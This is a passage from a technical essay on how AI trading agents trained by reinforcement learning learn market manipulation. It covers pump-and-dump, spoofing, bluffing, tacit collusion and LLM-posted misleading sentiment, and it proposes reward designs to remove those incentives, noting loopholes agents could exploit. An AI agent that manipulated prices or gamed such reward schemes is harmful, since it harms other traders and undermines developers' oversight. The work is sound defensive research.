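At the middle volatility, the agent earned more than the method with ten times as much data, and it was the only one of the five with a statistically significant profit. The article's text also describes the two-speed plan and the 5,000-order method as significant, but the two-speed plan has a p-value of 0.07, and the 5,000-order method was significant in 5% of repetitions, which is what chance alone would produce. At the lowest volatility, the 5,000-order method did better than the agent.

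The agent took much less risk than plans that earned several times as much, so its profit was more significant. At the middle volatility, its cash profit had a standard deviation of 0.0077, compared with 0.0501 for the numerical search with true parameters and 0.1978 for the method with 500 orders. Bad estimates of price impact can lead to very large trades, whose trading costs then far exceed any profit.

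The standard deviations also reveal something about what the agent learned. They were 0.0434, 0.0077 and 0.0051 at the three volatilities, which is about 2.6 times the volatility in each case. The risk comes from holding shares while news moves the price, so a constant ratio suggests that the agent traded in almost the same way all three times. Buying about 0.048 per step for 20 steps and then selling everything would produce this ratio. Under the formula for expected profit, that plan gives:

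| Part of expected profit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Information profit | 0 |
| Liquidity profit | −0.00029 |
| Own-impact profit | +0.00074 |
| Total | +0.00045 |

The total is close to the agent's measured average at the two lower volatilities. Own-impact profit is still about 0.0006 when calculated with the mid price after each trade, so under either convention the agent's whole expected profit comes from moving the price. This is an inference from the published figures, since Tsaknaki and colleagues measured only cash.

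The agent's profit at high volatility was not significant, and the article concludes that high volatility prevents traders from exploiting the opportunity. But if the agent traded the same way at every volatility, it had learned the same manipulation and had the same expected profit, and the test was too small to detect it. With a standard deviation of 0.0434, it would then have taken roughly 37,000 round trips to reach a t-statistic of 2, and the researchers ran 1,000. In that case, a firm that looked only at cash would have cleared an agent that had learned to manipulate the market.

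### How much did the agent really learn?

There is a problem with the training reward. When the agent buys v shares at a market price of S, its cash changes by

−Sv − κv²

where κv² is the cost of trading away from the mid price. But the article gives the reward at each step as

Sv − κv²

The first term has the opposite sign, so the agent earns a reward for spending money. That sign would be correct if v counted shares sold, but in this market a positive v raises the price, as a purchase does.

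The sign of the reward's first term explains why the agent bought first. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that the reward at each step favours a positive v. When they reversed that sign, which gives the correct formula for cash, the agent sold for 20 steps and bought everything back at the end. Both directions are equally profitable in this market because purchases and sales move the price equally. The agent's choice between them is therefore evidence about the reward formula but not about price impact.

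The forced closing trade explains the rest of the pattern. An agent that keeps buying until step 20 has to sell everything at step 21, so it will buy slowly and sell fast whether or not this is a good idea. If it buys α per step, its expected profit is

0.021α^1.1 − 0.126α²

The profit is positive for any α below about 0.137. It peaks at α = 0.07, at about 0.0005, roughly what the trained agent earned. So an untrained program that always bought a small fixed amount could have matched the agent. The agent never found the two-speed plan, which earns about twice as much by spreading its sales over the last three steps.

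The size of the trades does matter. The agent could buy up to 15 units per step, and buying the maximum every time would have lost about 28 per round trip. It ended up trading about a three-hundredth of the maximum, and Tsaknaki and colleagues report that its trades became smaller during training.

The printed reward formula doesn't explain the small trades either. If the closing sale doesn't count towards the reward, the agent should buy as much as it can, because each share adds almost its full price to the reward. If the closing sale does count, and we ignore the discount on later rewards, the total reward for a round trip is the negative of the profit from price movements, less trading costs. Buying slowly and selling at once would then score worse than not trading. The code may differ from the printed formula, or the small trades may be a side effect of how the networks were trained.

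I would therefore be cautious about the claim that the agent discovered manipulation by pursuing profit.

A cleaner experiment would reward the agent with its actual cash, include the closing sale, and let the agent choose when to start selling. It would also compare the agent with an untrained program that always buys a little. Tsaknaki and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they reversed the sign, but they reported only the size and direction of the trades, not the profit.

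In an earlier experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in 2020, as Tsaknaki and colleagues describe it, a genetic algorithm found a pump and dump in an artificial market. A genetic algorithm tries many strategies, keeps the most profitable ones and varies them at random. The market included trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising, so the manipulator's first purchases led them to buy and push the price up further. The trend followers would not have made these purchases without the manipulator, so the resulting profit is own-impact profit, although this too is an inference.

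### Profits that depend on other learning agents

Some learning agents make unusually high profits without moving the price in their favour. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that informed traders that learn by reinforcement can sustain profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", and that this makes the market less efficient. In some conditions, the agents learn strategies in which a price movement triggers a punishment for trading too aggressively. In others, a bias in the learning process has a similar effect.

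In a version of Kyle's model with two insiders, both earn more if they hold back than if they compete. Suppose both know an asset is worth $2 more than its price, and each share bought raises the price by $0.001. Each insider buys 667 shares and earns $444 if they compete, but buys 500 shares and earns $500 if they both hold back.

| Per insider | Information profit | Own-impact profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
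| Competing | +$889 | −$444 | +$444 |
| Holding back | +$750 | −$250 | +$500 |

Holding back reduces information profit, but it reduces the cost of price impact by more. Own-impact profit is negative in both cases, so a developer checking for a positive figure would find nothing wrong. The price rises by $1.00 instead of $1.33, which leaves it further from the asset's value.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that each have to trade a large order. The researchers trained ten pairs of agents, each with 100 shares to trade over ten steps. In all ten pairs, both agents paid less than they would have in the Nash equilibrium, where each does the best it can given the other's strategy. They still paid more than if both had spread their trades evenly. The researchers set volatility to a billionth, so the price would have stayed almost at its starting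 level of $10 if neither agent had traded. The measured costs therefore come almost entirely from price impact and trading costs, and news has no effect on them.

An agent can also profit from another trader's price impact. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025), a market maker learned to make money while another trader was buying a large number of shares in equal pieces. It did worse when the other trader was selling. The buyer's costs did not rise significantly and may have fallen. The buyer would have pushed the price up anyway, so the market maker's gain from holding shares during the rise is information profit. Its earnings from the spread are liquidity profit. The results don't separate the two, but they show no sign of manipulation.

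Learning agents can harm a market while making less money. The simulated traders in *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) try out different trades to learn, which adds noise to prices. When many of them trade together, the noise makes it harder for each one to learn. Their profits fall, and the market becomes less efficient and less liquid than in the benchmark without this learning problem. These are much the same harms as those in Kyle and Viswanathan's test, but no agent is pursuing a scheme and there is no manipulative profit to remove from the reward.

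Newer agents may also be able to influence prices without trading. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning trader that controls a language model and can use it to post on a social media feed that other traders read. To separate this agent's manipulative profit from its information profit, a developer would have to block its posts as well as its orders in the control run. Otherwise, a misleading post would raise the price in both runs, and the gain would look like information profit.

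### Would the same thing happen in a live market?

All of these agents traded in simulated markets or mathematical models, and their profits depend on features that a real market may not have. For example, the round trips that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied make money only if the bid-ask spread is almost zero.

The evidence on spoofing is closer to real trading, because Cartea and colleagues used Nasdaq data to test their conditions. But the data show how traders respond to ordinary changes in the order book, many of which reflect real supply and demand. Traders might respond less to an imbalance that an agent created, as some did in the simulations by Wang and colleagues, especially if the agent did so repeatedly.

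Benchmark manipulation needs the fewest special conditions. The agent needs a large enough external holding, a reward that includes it, and a price that responds to its trades. People have manipulated real benchmarks. Shearer and colleagues mention that US and UK regulators fined six banks over $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates. These experiments don't show how often firms give live agents such a reward, or how much of those agents' profit comes from moving prices. Finding out would require the firms' trading records, including their external holdings, and a credible estimate of the undisturbed price.

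## Profits that the split misassigns

Even a developer who knew the undisturbed price exactly could misjudge some agents, because the split only reprices the trades an agent made. It doesn't account for why the agent made each trade, or whether anyone would have traded with it if it hadn't placed its other orders.

### Selling first in order to buy cheaply

Some traders profit only by combining what they know with a false impression they give others. *Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yilmaz, 2004) studies a trader who knows what an asset is worth and can trade it several times before everyone else finds out. In the paper's numerical example, the trader makes three trades of one share each. The share is worth either $1 or nothing, and market makers initially put the chance of $1 at 25%. They think there is a 90% chance the trader is informed and a 10% chance it is a noise trader.

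Suppose the trader knows that the share is worth $1, and the market makers assume that informed traders never trade against their knowledge. Three purchases cost 86.4, 92.5 and 96.1 cents, for a profit of 25.1 cents. The trader makes more by first selling a share for only 1.7 cents and then buying two. Under the market makers' assumption, only a noise trader would sell and then buy, so they return to their original estimate and charge 25 cents for each of the two shares. The trader's total profit is then 51.7 cents.

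The mid price means little in this example because the quotes are so far apart. The table therefore uses the market makers' starting estimate of 25 cents as the undisturbed price and combines liquidity profit with own-impact profit.

| Strategy | Information profit | Liquidity and own-impact profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy three times | +$2.25 | −$2.00 | +$0.25 |
| Sell once, then buy twice | +$0.75 | −$0.23 | +$0.52 |

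The trader who sells first looks like an ordinary informed trader with unusually low costs. The false sale saves the trader from the price rise that honest purchases would have caused. Because the sale doesn't earn money from a distorted price, a developer searching for positive own-impact profit would find nothing.

This trick gains much less when market makers expect it. In equilibrium, the trader sells first only about 1.6% of the time and earns 25.4 cents on average, 1.4% more than in a market where informed traders always trade honestly. Chakraborty and Yilmaz proved that with enough trading periods, every equilibrium includes some trading of this kind. If informed traders never did it, a single contrary trade would convince the market makers that the trader knew nothing. The trader could then trade at the original price in every remaining period, and with enough periods the profits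 would outweigh any loss on the first trade.

In *Information in securities markets*, Baruch and Back (2004) also found an equilibrium in which the informed trader randomises, and they call trading against one's own information bluffing. In *Market Price Manipulation in a Sequential Trade Model*, Takayama computed how often bluffing happens in a four-period example. The market maker thinks there is a 1% chance that a share is worth $1. A trader who knows that it is worth $1 still sells about 7% of the time, for 0.2 cents, when buying would cost 16.5 cents. The figures imply that the trader expects to make $2.10 on later trades after selling, compared with 27 cents after buying.

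In a later model, Chakraborty and Yilmaz added traders who know less than the insider but more than the market maker. These traders follow the insider's trades, which gives the insider another reason to mislead.

People also bluff in the laboratory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Dynamic Informed Trading*, told 80 students what an asset was worth and had them trade it with a computerised market maker for 5 or 15 periods. When spreads were narrow, at least 95% of them traded against their information at least once in a round, compared with 67% to 70% when spreads were wide. Not all of this was strategic, since about 16% of trades in the final period also went against the students' information, when they had no later trades to recover the loss.

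### Dividing a joint profit

One way to divide the 51.7 cents between knowledge and the false sale is to remove each in turn and see how much profit disappears.

Without the false sale, the trader would make 25.1 cents by buying honestly, so the false sale accounts for 26.6 cents and knowledge for the rest. But if we remove the knowledge first, all the profit disappears, so by this calculation the false sale contributes nothing. The market makers never sell for less than 25 cents or buy for more, so an uninformed trader can't do better than not trade.

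| Removed first | Due to knowledge | Due to the false sale |
|---|---|---|
| False sale | 25.1 cents | 26.6 cents |
| Knowledge | 51.7 cents | 0 cents |
| Average of the two | 38.4 cents | 13.3 cents |

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a gain that several contributors produce together. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the contributors. The shares always sum to the total gain, and nobody has to choose which contributor comes first.

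The developer still has to decide what the trader would do without the knowledge. Instead of staying out, it might make the same three trades and lose 23.3 cents on average. Under that assumption, removing the knowledge first assigns 75 cents to the knowledge and −23.3 cents to the false sale, the same figures as in the split. The false sale's Shapley value is then 1.7 cents instead of 13.3.

The answer also depends on what the market makers expect. In equilibrium, the trader earns the same by selling first as by buying first, so removing the false sale does not reduce its profit, and the sale's Shapley value is zero if an uninformed trader would stay out. But the possibility of a false sale still benefits the trader, because it makes the market makers slightly less sure that a buyer is informed, so even honest purchases cost a little less.

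A fair division also doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to manipulate. If the developer deducted the false sale's 13.3 cents, the trader would keep 38.4 cents, more than the 25.1 cents from trading honestly. The deduction would have to be at least 26.6 cents to remove the advantage of selling first.

### Hiding what one knows

Some regulations require company insiders to publish their trades afterwards. If an insider always bought in proportion to what they knew, publication would reveal all of it. Huddart, Hughes and Levine showed in *Public disclosure and dissimulation of insider trades* (2001) that the insider can hide some of this information by adding random trades.

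*Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, gives formulas for a more general model that includes this one. The formulas can be applied to two trading periods with the same standard deviations as in the earlier example of Kyle's insider: $2 for the asset's value and 1,000 shares for noise traders' orders. An insider who knows that the asset is worth $2 more than its price then plans to buy 707 shares in the first period, plus a random number with a standard deviation of 707. About 16% of the time, the random number is negative enough that the insider sells instead.

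The table compares the expected profit when the random number is zero with the expected profit when it is −1,000. (Both totals are a dollar less than the sum of the two profits shown, because of rounding.)

| Random number | First trade | Profit on it | Second trade | Profit on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buy 707 | +$1,061 | Buy 707 | +$354 | +$1,414 |
| −1,000 | Sell 293 | −$646 | Buy 1,707 | +$2,061 | +$1,414 |

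The expected total is the same for any random number, which is why the insider is willing to randomise. The insider ends up with 1,414 shares in both rows, so information profit is $2,828 and own-impact profit is −$1,414 in each, again using the price after impact. The split is the same for an insider who simply bought and one who first misled the market with a sale.

Whether this is a failure depends on whether hiding is wrong. Huddart, Hughes and Levine call it dissimulation, "a phenomenon distinct from manipulation". But under the definition Chakraborty and Yilmaz use, a strategy is manipulative if it includes a trade that loses money given what the trader knows. Selling 293 underpriced shares is such a trade.

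Kyle and Viswanathan regard bluffing as benign. Takayama (2018), in *Analysis of Price Manipulation and Dynamic Informed Trading in Securities Markets*, points out that trading against one's information isn't illegal price manipulation under their two-part test, although insider trading is illegal anyway. In Chakraborty and Yilmaz's model, bluffing makes prices less informative but also less sensitive to each order, so it harms price accuracy but not liquidity, and the test requires both harms. This is a rather generous reading of liquidity, because noise traders pay more to trade overall. The market makers break even, so the insider's extra profit comes from the noise traders.

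Insiders also hide their information partly because they must disclose their trades. Huddart, Hughes and Levine found that even when the insider adds random trades, disclosure makes prices accurate sooner and reduces the insider's profit, compared with Kyle's model. But Yan and colleagues found that an insider who expects plenty of new information later uses all of today's information at once. A trading agent that receives fresh signals every day may therefore have little reason to hide its information with random trades.

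### Winning more trades at the usual spread

In the earlier example of the spoofing strategy that Cartea and colleagues derived, fake orders cut the market maker's average wait for a buyer from five steps to two, and all of its profit was still liquidity profit. Suppose the market maker also waits five steps on average to buy each 100 shares. Over 7,000 steps, it would complete 700 round trips and make $7,000 without the fake orders, or complete 1,000 and make $10,000 with them.

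The extra $3,000 depends on the fake orders, but better estimates of the undisturbed price wouldn't reveal it, because the quotes never moved.

To find the $3,000, a developer could rerun the simulation once for each order that never traded, removing that order and keeping the agent's other orders the same. An order that never traded can have affected the agent's profit only by changing what other traders did. Such an order usually reduces an honest buyer's profit, since a visible buy order tends to raise the price before the buyer gets any shares. If an agent regularly gains from these orders, the developer has reason to suspect spoofing, but not proof of it, because an honest market maker's unfilled bid may also happen to attract a buyer for its offer.

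### Paying to learn how the price will respond

*Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012) examined about six weeks of trading in 2010 in E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Of 30 high-frequency traders, eight made money overall on the orders they placed for immediate execution, but all eight lost money on the smallest of these orders. Their orders for up to ten contracts earned about $3.50 a contract before costs of roughly $6.35, while their larger orders earned about $7.80. On average, each of the eight lost about $7,150 a day, or 7% of its daily profit, on orders for up to 20 contracts.

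Clark-Joseph argues that traders use the small orders to gather information. In this market, traders can easily predict whether the next orders will be purchases or sales, but not how far those orders will move the price. A trader can find out by buying one contract and watching whether others replace it with new offers. If they don't, supply is thin and the coming purchases will probably raise the price, so the trader places a large buy order ahead of them. Traders learn more from their own test orders than from other people's because they know that no news prompted their own.

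In Clark-Joseph's model, the expected gain from testing is

N × d × u × (1 − c) − c

where N is the size of the large order, d is the chance that the trader can predict incoming orders, u is the chance that supply is thin, and c is the trading cost per contract. Prices and costs are in ticks, the smallest amount by which the price can change. With N = 100, d = 0.5, u = 0.3 and c = 0.6, the gain is 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 ticks, or $67.50. Without the test, each contract bought ahead of predicted purchases would gain 0.3 ticks on average and cost 0.6, so the trader would stay out.

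In the model, the trader's own orders don't move the price, so the later gain counts as information profit of 15 ticks and the trading costs as a liquidity loss of 9.6 ticks. But Mani could use the same test to find out when purchases will raise the price more than sales lower it. The profit from his scheme would still be own-impact profit, because his own purchases would cause the rise. The classification of the later gain therefore depends on whether the price would have risen without the trader, not on the test order.

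Often the price would have risen without the trader's purchase, but by less. Suppose the trader buys 100 contracts, which raises the price by half a tick, other people's purchases raise it by one more tick, and the trader then sells. The information profit is 100 ticks and the own-impact profit is 50. If costs are 60 ticks each way, neither profit alone would cover the total of 120, and the 30 ticks left after costs are again a joint profit.

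Clark-Joseph calls exploratory trading a costly way of acquiring information, while Fox and colleagues call the same traders' activities "arguably manipulative". The data favour Clark-Joseph's account of what the small orders are for. Changes in the order book after a trader's own small orders helped explain that trader's later profits, but explained little or nothing about other traders' profits. The data don't show how much of the later price rise the traders caused themselves.

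### Changing what the asset is worth

So far, the agent's orders have changed only the price, but orders can also change the asset's value. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) describes a case in which managers use their company's share price to judge whether an investment is worthwhile. A trader who has no information about the company can therefore sell borrowed shares, push the price down and lead the managers to cancel a good investment. The company is then worth less, and the trader buys the shares back at a lower price.

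Suppose a share is worth $10 if the company builds a factory and $8.50 if it doesn't. The trader sells 1,000 borrowed shares at an average of $9.60, the managers cancel the factory, and the trader buys the shares back at an average of $8.70. The profit is $900. How the split classifies it depends on whether the managers' decision changes in the control run:

| Control run | Information profit | Liquidity and own-impact profit | Total |
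|---|---|---|---|
| Managers respond to the price and build the factory | $0 | +$900 | +$900 |
| Managers cancel regardless | +$1,500 | −$600 | +$900 |

Most market simulators generate the asset's value independently of trading, as in the second row, so the trader looks like an analyst who foresaw the cancellation. Measuring price accuracy wouldn't reveal the harm either, which is that nobody built the factory. The trader's sales moved the price toward $8.50, where it ends up, and that price is now correct.

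*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows that someone trying to distort a price can make it more accurate on average. Other traders can profit at the manipulator's expense if they know the asset's value, so more of them pay to learn it.

In Kyle's model, with the standard deviations used above, an insider expects to make $1,000. If research costs $1,500, nobody does it, and the price is typically wrong by $2. If a manipulator whose direction nobody can predict then enters, and its trades double the standard deviation of uninformed orders to 2,000 shares, an insider can expect $2,000. Someone therefore does the research, and the typical error falls to $1.41. If the manipulator has an external holding that gains from the distortion, the split would still show own-impact profit. In a comparison with a control run that removed the manipulator but kept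 the informed trader, the manipulator would also appear to have made the price less accurate, because the control would include research that nobody would have done without the manipulator.

### Testing for distorted inferences directly

Another approach is to ignore the accounting and check whether the agent trades against its own estimate of value. The definition that Chakraborty and Yilmaz use suggests a formula. If the agent thinks the asset is worth v̂ and buys x shares at price p (with x negative for a sale), the test flags the trade when

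(v̂ − p)x < 0

In other words, it flags purchases above the agent's estimate and sales below it.

| Trade | Trader's estimate of value | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst buys at $10.10 | $10.825 | No |
| Mani buys at $11.00 | $10.05 | Yes |
| A saver with no information buys at $10.10 | $10.05 | Yes |
| The trader who sells first receives 1.7 cents | $1.00 | Yes |
| The insider's random number leads to a sale | $2 above the starting price | Yes |
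| The spoofing market maker sells at $10.10 | $10.05 | No |

The test catches the trader who sells first, whom the split misses. It also wrongly flags the saver, who has only paid the spread, but a developer can fix that by comparing the estimate with the mid price instead of the trade price. The spoofer is harder to catch because its misleading orders never trade. The developer could check whether each order pushes the mid price away from the agent's estimate, but an honest purchase by someone who thinks the current price is about right does that too.

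The test also needs a figure for v̂, and a learned policy, which turns inputs into orders, may not contain one. Some training methods include a second network that estimates future reward, and a developer could compare its output for 1,000 shares and 1,001 shares to see what one more share is worth to the agent. But that figure includes whatever the agent expects to gain by moving the price. An agent that had learned Mani's scheme might value a share at about $10.78, the average price at which it expects to sell, so most of its purchases would look honest.

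Training a separate model on the agent's inputs to predict what the asset would be worth if the agent didn't trade would be better. In the factory example, this gives $10, so the test flags the sale at $9.60. An estimate that included the agent's own effect would be $8.50, and the sale would pass. But the separate model measures what the agent could have worked out from its inputs rather than what its policy uses. An agent that never learned to interpret earnings reports might buy after a bad one, and the test would flag an innocent mistake.

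The developer can find out what the policy uses by changing the information about value, keeping the other inputs the same, and seeing how the orders change. In the equilibrium of Kyle's model, the insider always buys more when the news is better. An agent that sells on good news and buys later is probably selling first to mislead the market.

Averaging the orders over many runs would not flag the insider who adds random trades as manipulative, because $2 of good news still leads to an average first purchase of 707 shares. Nor would it flag the equilibrium trader in Chakraborty and Yilmaz's example, who buys first 98% of the time. It would flag an agent trained against market makers that always assume honesty, because that agent would learn to sell first every time.

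No version of this test can separate harmful bluffing from benign bluffing using the agent's orders and estimates alone. In both cases, the agent knowingly pushes the price the wrong way so that others draw the wrong conclusion. The two can differ only in how they affect accuracy and liquidity, which the developer has to measure separately.

The alternative is to prohibit bluffing and accept a lower profit. In Chakraborty and Yilmaz's three-trade example, bluffing raises the equilibrium profit by only 1.4%. In their four-trade example, where traders bluff on both good and bad news, it raises profit by about 16.5%.

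## Building a reward from the split

An agent's cash profit over a round trip is N + L + O, where N is its information profit, L its liquidity profit and O its own-impact profit. O is positive for Mani and negative for an honest informed trader, so a developer can't just subtract O from cash profit and expect both to behave well.

### Revaluing the holding changes nothing

The least disruptive idea is to keep the cash reward but value the agent's shares at the undisturbed price while it holds them, so that pushing the price up brings no paper gain. This changes the timing of the agent's reward but not the total.

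Let q be the agent's holding before a trade, and let M be whatever price the developer uses to value it. With x and p again standing for the shares bought and the price paid, the reward at step t is

r_t = −x_t p_t + q_{t+1}M_{t+1} − q_t M_t

In the sum over the whole episode, every valuation except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The first and last are zero because a round trip starts and ends with no holding. The sum is therefore −Σxp, the cash profit, for any M.

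| Mani's shares valued at | Ten days of buying | Ten days of selling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (cash only) | −$105,500 | +$107,750 | +$2,250 |
| Actual mid price | +$5,000 | −$2,750 | +$2,250 |
| Undisturbed price | −$5,000 | +$7,250 | +$2,250 |

This is a case of potential-based shaping. Reward shaping means changing the number a learning agent maximises so that it learns different behaviour, or learns the same behaviour faster. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that one kind of change never alters which policies are best. The developer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and adds

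γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to each reward. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward that arrives one step later. For the trading agent, Φ is the value of its holding and γ is 1. With γ at 0.99, a developer who left it out of the formula would pay Mani an unintended bonus of about $1,000 for every day he held his 10,000 shares.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, gives an example of what can go wrong with other kinds of bonus. Researchers training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle rewarded it for moving towards its goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. If the bonus had been based on a potential, the agent would have lost on one half of the circle what it gained on the other.

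Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that isn't potential-based may change which policy is best. They saw this as a danger, but a developer who wants to stop manipulation needs the best policy to change, so the added reward can't be potential-based.

Cheridito and Weiss use shaping for its usual purpose of speeding up learning. They add the change in the mid-price value of their market maker's holding to the reward, so the agent doesn't have to wait until the end of an episode to learn whether a purchase was good. Their agent may keep a limited number of shares at the end, also valued at the mid price. If a developer sets that limit above zero, the valuations no longer cancel completely, and an agent can gain by pushing up the price just before the episode ends.

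Revaluing at the undisturbed price might still delay manipulation. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of what each action is worth. Mani's ten days of buying look like a $5,000 loss at the undisturbed price and a $5,000 gain under the other valuation, so an agent might take longer to discover his scheme at the undisturbed price, but it can eventually discover it. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) gave their agent no reward until the end of 2,000 simulated trading days. It still learned to buy, push the price up and sell, about nine times per run, for an average return of 37.7%.

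### Leaving out own-impact profit

To change the incentive, the developer has to reprice the trades themselves. The simplest way is to drop O:

R₁ = N + L

This pays the agent as if its orders had never moved the mid price. Mani's reward is −$1,000, so he would do better not to trade. The trader with the private contract gets −$300 instead of $29,400.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a general method of this kind. The paper calls part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it, and gives the market price of an asset as an example. The method starts with a diagram of how the agent's action affects everything else, including its reward. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part.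 To calculate it, the developer works out how the delicate part would have behaved under some default action and uses those values in the reward. If the delicate part is the mid price and the default is to place no orders, the result is R₁.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path. If a random action makes the second agent knock the person in by accident, it then takes the short path, because the method calculates the default from the current state at each decision. A trading agent trained this way would sell at a price it had raised by accident. Under R₁, which uses a single control run for the whole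 episode, it would get no credit for the higher price.

Removing the path through the price also prevents the agent from intending to move the price, under one definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under this definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the diagram has a path from its decision to its reward through that outcome.

But an agent can do harm without intending to. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained systems to recommend articles to simulated users whose tastes drifted towards the articles they saw. Removing the incentive to change those tastes slowed the drift, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method makes an agent safe only where side effects are unlikely to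 be bad.

In a market, the side effects can be very bad, because R₁ also removes the agent's reason to avoid moving the price. For example, the analyst knows that the mid price will jump to $10.825 after the announcement. Each lot of 1,000 shares adds $675 to R₁ (77.5 cents of information profit per share minus ten cents for the spread), no matter how many lots the analyst has already bought.

| Lots bought | R₁ | Own-impact profit | Cash profit |
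|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +$4,725 | −$2,100 | +$2,625 |
| 10 | +$6,750 | −$4,500 | +$2,250 |
| 20 | +$13,500 | −$19,000 | −$5,500 |

Buying seven lots would earn the most cash, but an agent trained on R₁ would buy as many as its limits allowed. After 20 lots the mid price would be $12.05, far above the share's value, so an agent with no incentive to manipulate would make the price less accurate than Mani did.

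R₁ also has a loophole that lets an agent raise its reward just by widening the spread before it trades. Suppose the bid is $10.00 and only 100 shares are on offer at $10.10, with the next offer at $10.30. A market maker buys those 100 shares, which raises the mid price from $10.05 to $10.15. Somebody then sells it 1,000 shares at $10.00, which is now 15 cents below the mid price instead of five. The order book refills, and the market maker sells all 1,100 shares at $10.10. Its cash profit is $100, the same as if it had never bought the first 100 shares. But L is now $200 and O is −$100, so R₁ has doubled.

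### Charging losses without crediting gains

Both problems arise because R₁ ignores negative own-impact profit. The second reward ignores only positive own-impact profit:

R₂ = N + L + min(O, 0)

The last term is O when O is negative and zero otherwise.

| Trader | Cash profit | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's insider | +$1,000 | +$2,000 | +$1,000 |
| Analyst (10 lots) | +$2,250 | +$6,750 | +$2,250 |
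| Honest market maker | +$20 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Spoofer | +$60 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Mani | +$2,250 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Trader with private contract | +$29,400 | −$300 | −$300 |

For the insider and the analyst, R₂ equals cash profit at every order size, so they choose the same orders as before. The spoofer gets the same reward as the honest market maker, so it has no incentive either to place fake orders or to avoid them. Deducting a small fee for each cancelled order would give it a reason to avoid them.

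The developer has to apply R₂ to the whole round trip, because the result of applying it step by step depends on how own-impact profit is divided among the steps. If each step's own-impact profit is the number of shares traded times the displacement, Mani loses $4,500 on his purchases and gains $7,750 on his sales. If each step's profit is instead the change in the value of his holding caused by his own orders, he gains $5,500 while buying and loses $2,250 while selling. Both methods give a total of $3,250, but a step-by-step rule would charge him $4,500 under the first and $2,250 under the second.

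Mani deserves either charge, but both would also fall on honest traders. Suppose purchases and sales both move the quotes by ten cents. An investor buys five lots, sees good news raise the price by 15 cents, and sells, making $750 in cash. Own-impact profit is −$1,000 on the purchases and +$1,500 on the sales, and the spread costs $500. Charging for own-impact profit on the purchases but ignoring it on the sales gives a reward of −$750, so an agent would learn to pass up a good trade. Over the whole round trip, R₂ is $250 with the mid price taken before each trade, and the full $750 with the halfway price.

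Applying the rule to whole round trips creates a different weakness. Suppose an agent makes the analyst's trades and then carries out Mani's scheme. Counted as two round trips, these earn a reward of $2,250 − $1,000 = $1,250. But if the agent still holds one share from the first when it starts the second, they become a single round trip with an own-impact profit of −$4,500 + $3,250 = −$1,250. Because this is negative, R₂ equals the full cash profit of about $4,500, including everything the agent made by manipulating. The developer can prevent this particular trick by treating a round trip as finished once the holding falls below, say, 5% of its peak.

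The same weakness appears within a single round trip. An informed agent that expects to lose $1,000 to price impact can use fake orders to cut the loss to $200, which raises R₂ by $800. The trader who sells first to buy cheaply also keeps all the joint profit. R₂ stops agents from making money on their price impact overall, but it doesn't stop them from using deception to reduce the cost of that impact.

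### Giving gains a smaller weight

R₂ can also penalize honest trading when the estimate of own-impact profit is noisy. Suppose an honest market maker earns $20 on a round trip and its true own-impact profit is zero, but the developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $100. Half the time the estimate is positive, and the developer withholds that amount. When the estimate is negative, the reward stays at $20, because estimated information profit rises by as much as estimated own-impact profit falls. The average deduction is about $40, so the market maker's average reward is about −$20 and it learns to stop quoting.

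Averaging the estimate over many round trips before applying the rule reduces this problem. With 100 of them, the standard deviation falls to $10 and the average deduction to $4. But this also lets manipulative gains on one trade offset honest losses on another. A developer might prefer to deduct only part of each gain:

R₃ = N + L + min(O, 0) + w × max(O, 0)

where w is a weight between zero and one. With w at one half, noise costs the market maker $20 on average instead of $40.

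Unfortunately, manipulation can survive a large cut. In the concave-impact model that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied, a plan that buys α per step earns an own-impact profit of Aα^1.1 and pays trading costs of Bα². An agent trained on R₃ therefore maximises

wAα^1.1 − Bα²

The best α is where the derivative is zero:

α = (1.1wA / 2B)^(1/0.9)

So the weight multiplies the size of every trade by w^(1/0.9). At the original optimum, where w is 1, trading costs are exactly 55% of own-impact profit, and the agent keeps the other 45% as cash. With a smaller weight, own-impact profit shrinks by a factor of w^(1.1/0.9) and costs shrink by w^(2/0.9). The share of the original cash profit that survives is

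(w^1.222 − 0.55w^2.222) / 0.45

The same steps for square-root impact, where the exponent δ is 0.5 instead of 0.1, give 4w³ − 3w⁴.

| Weight on gains | Trade size (δ = 0.1) | Cash profit left (δ = 0.1) | Cash profit left (δ = 0.5) |
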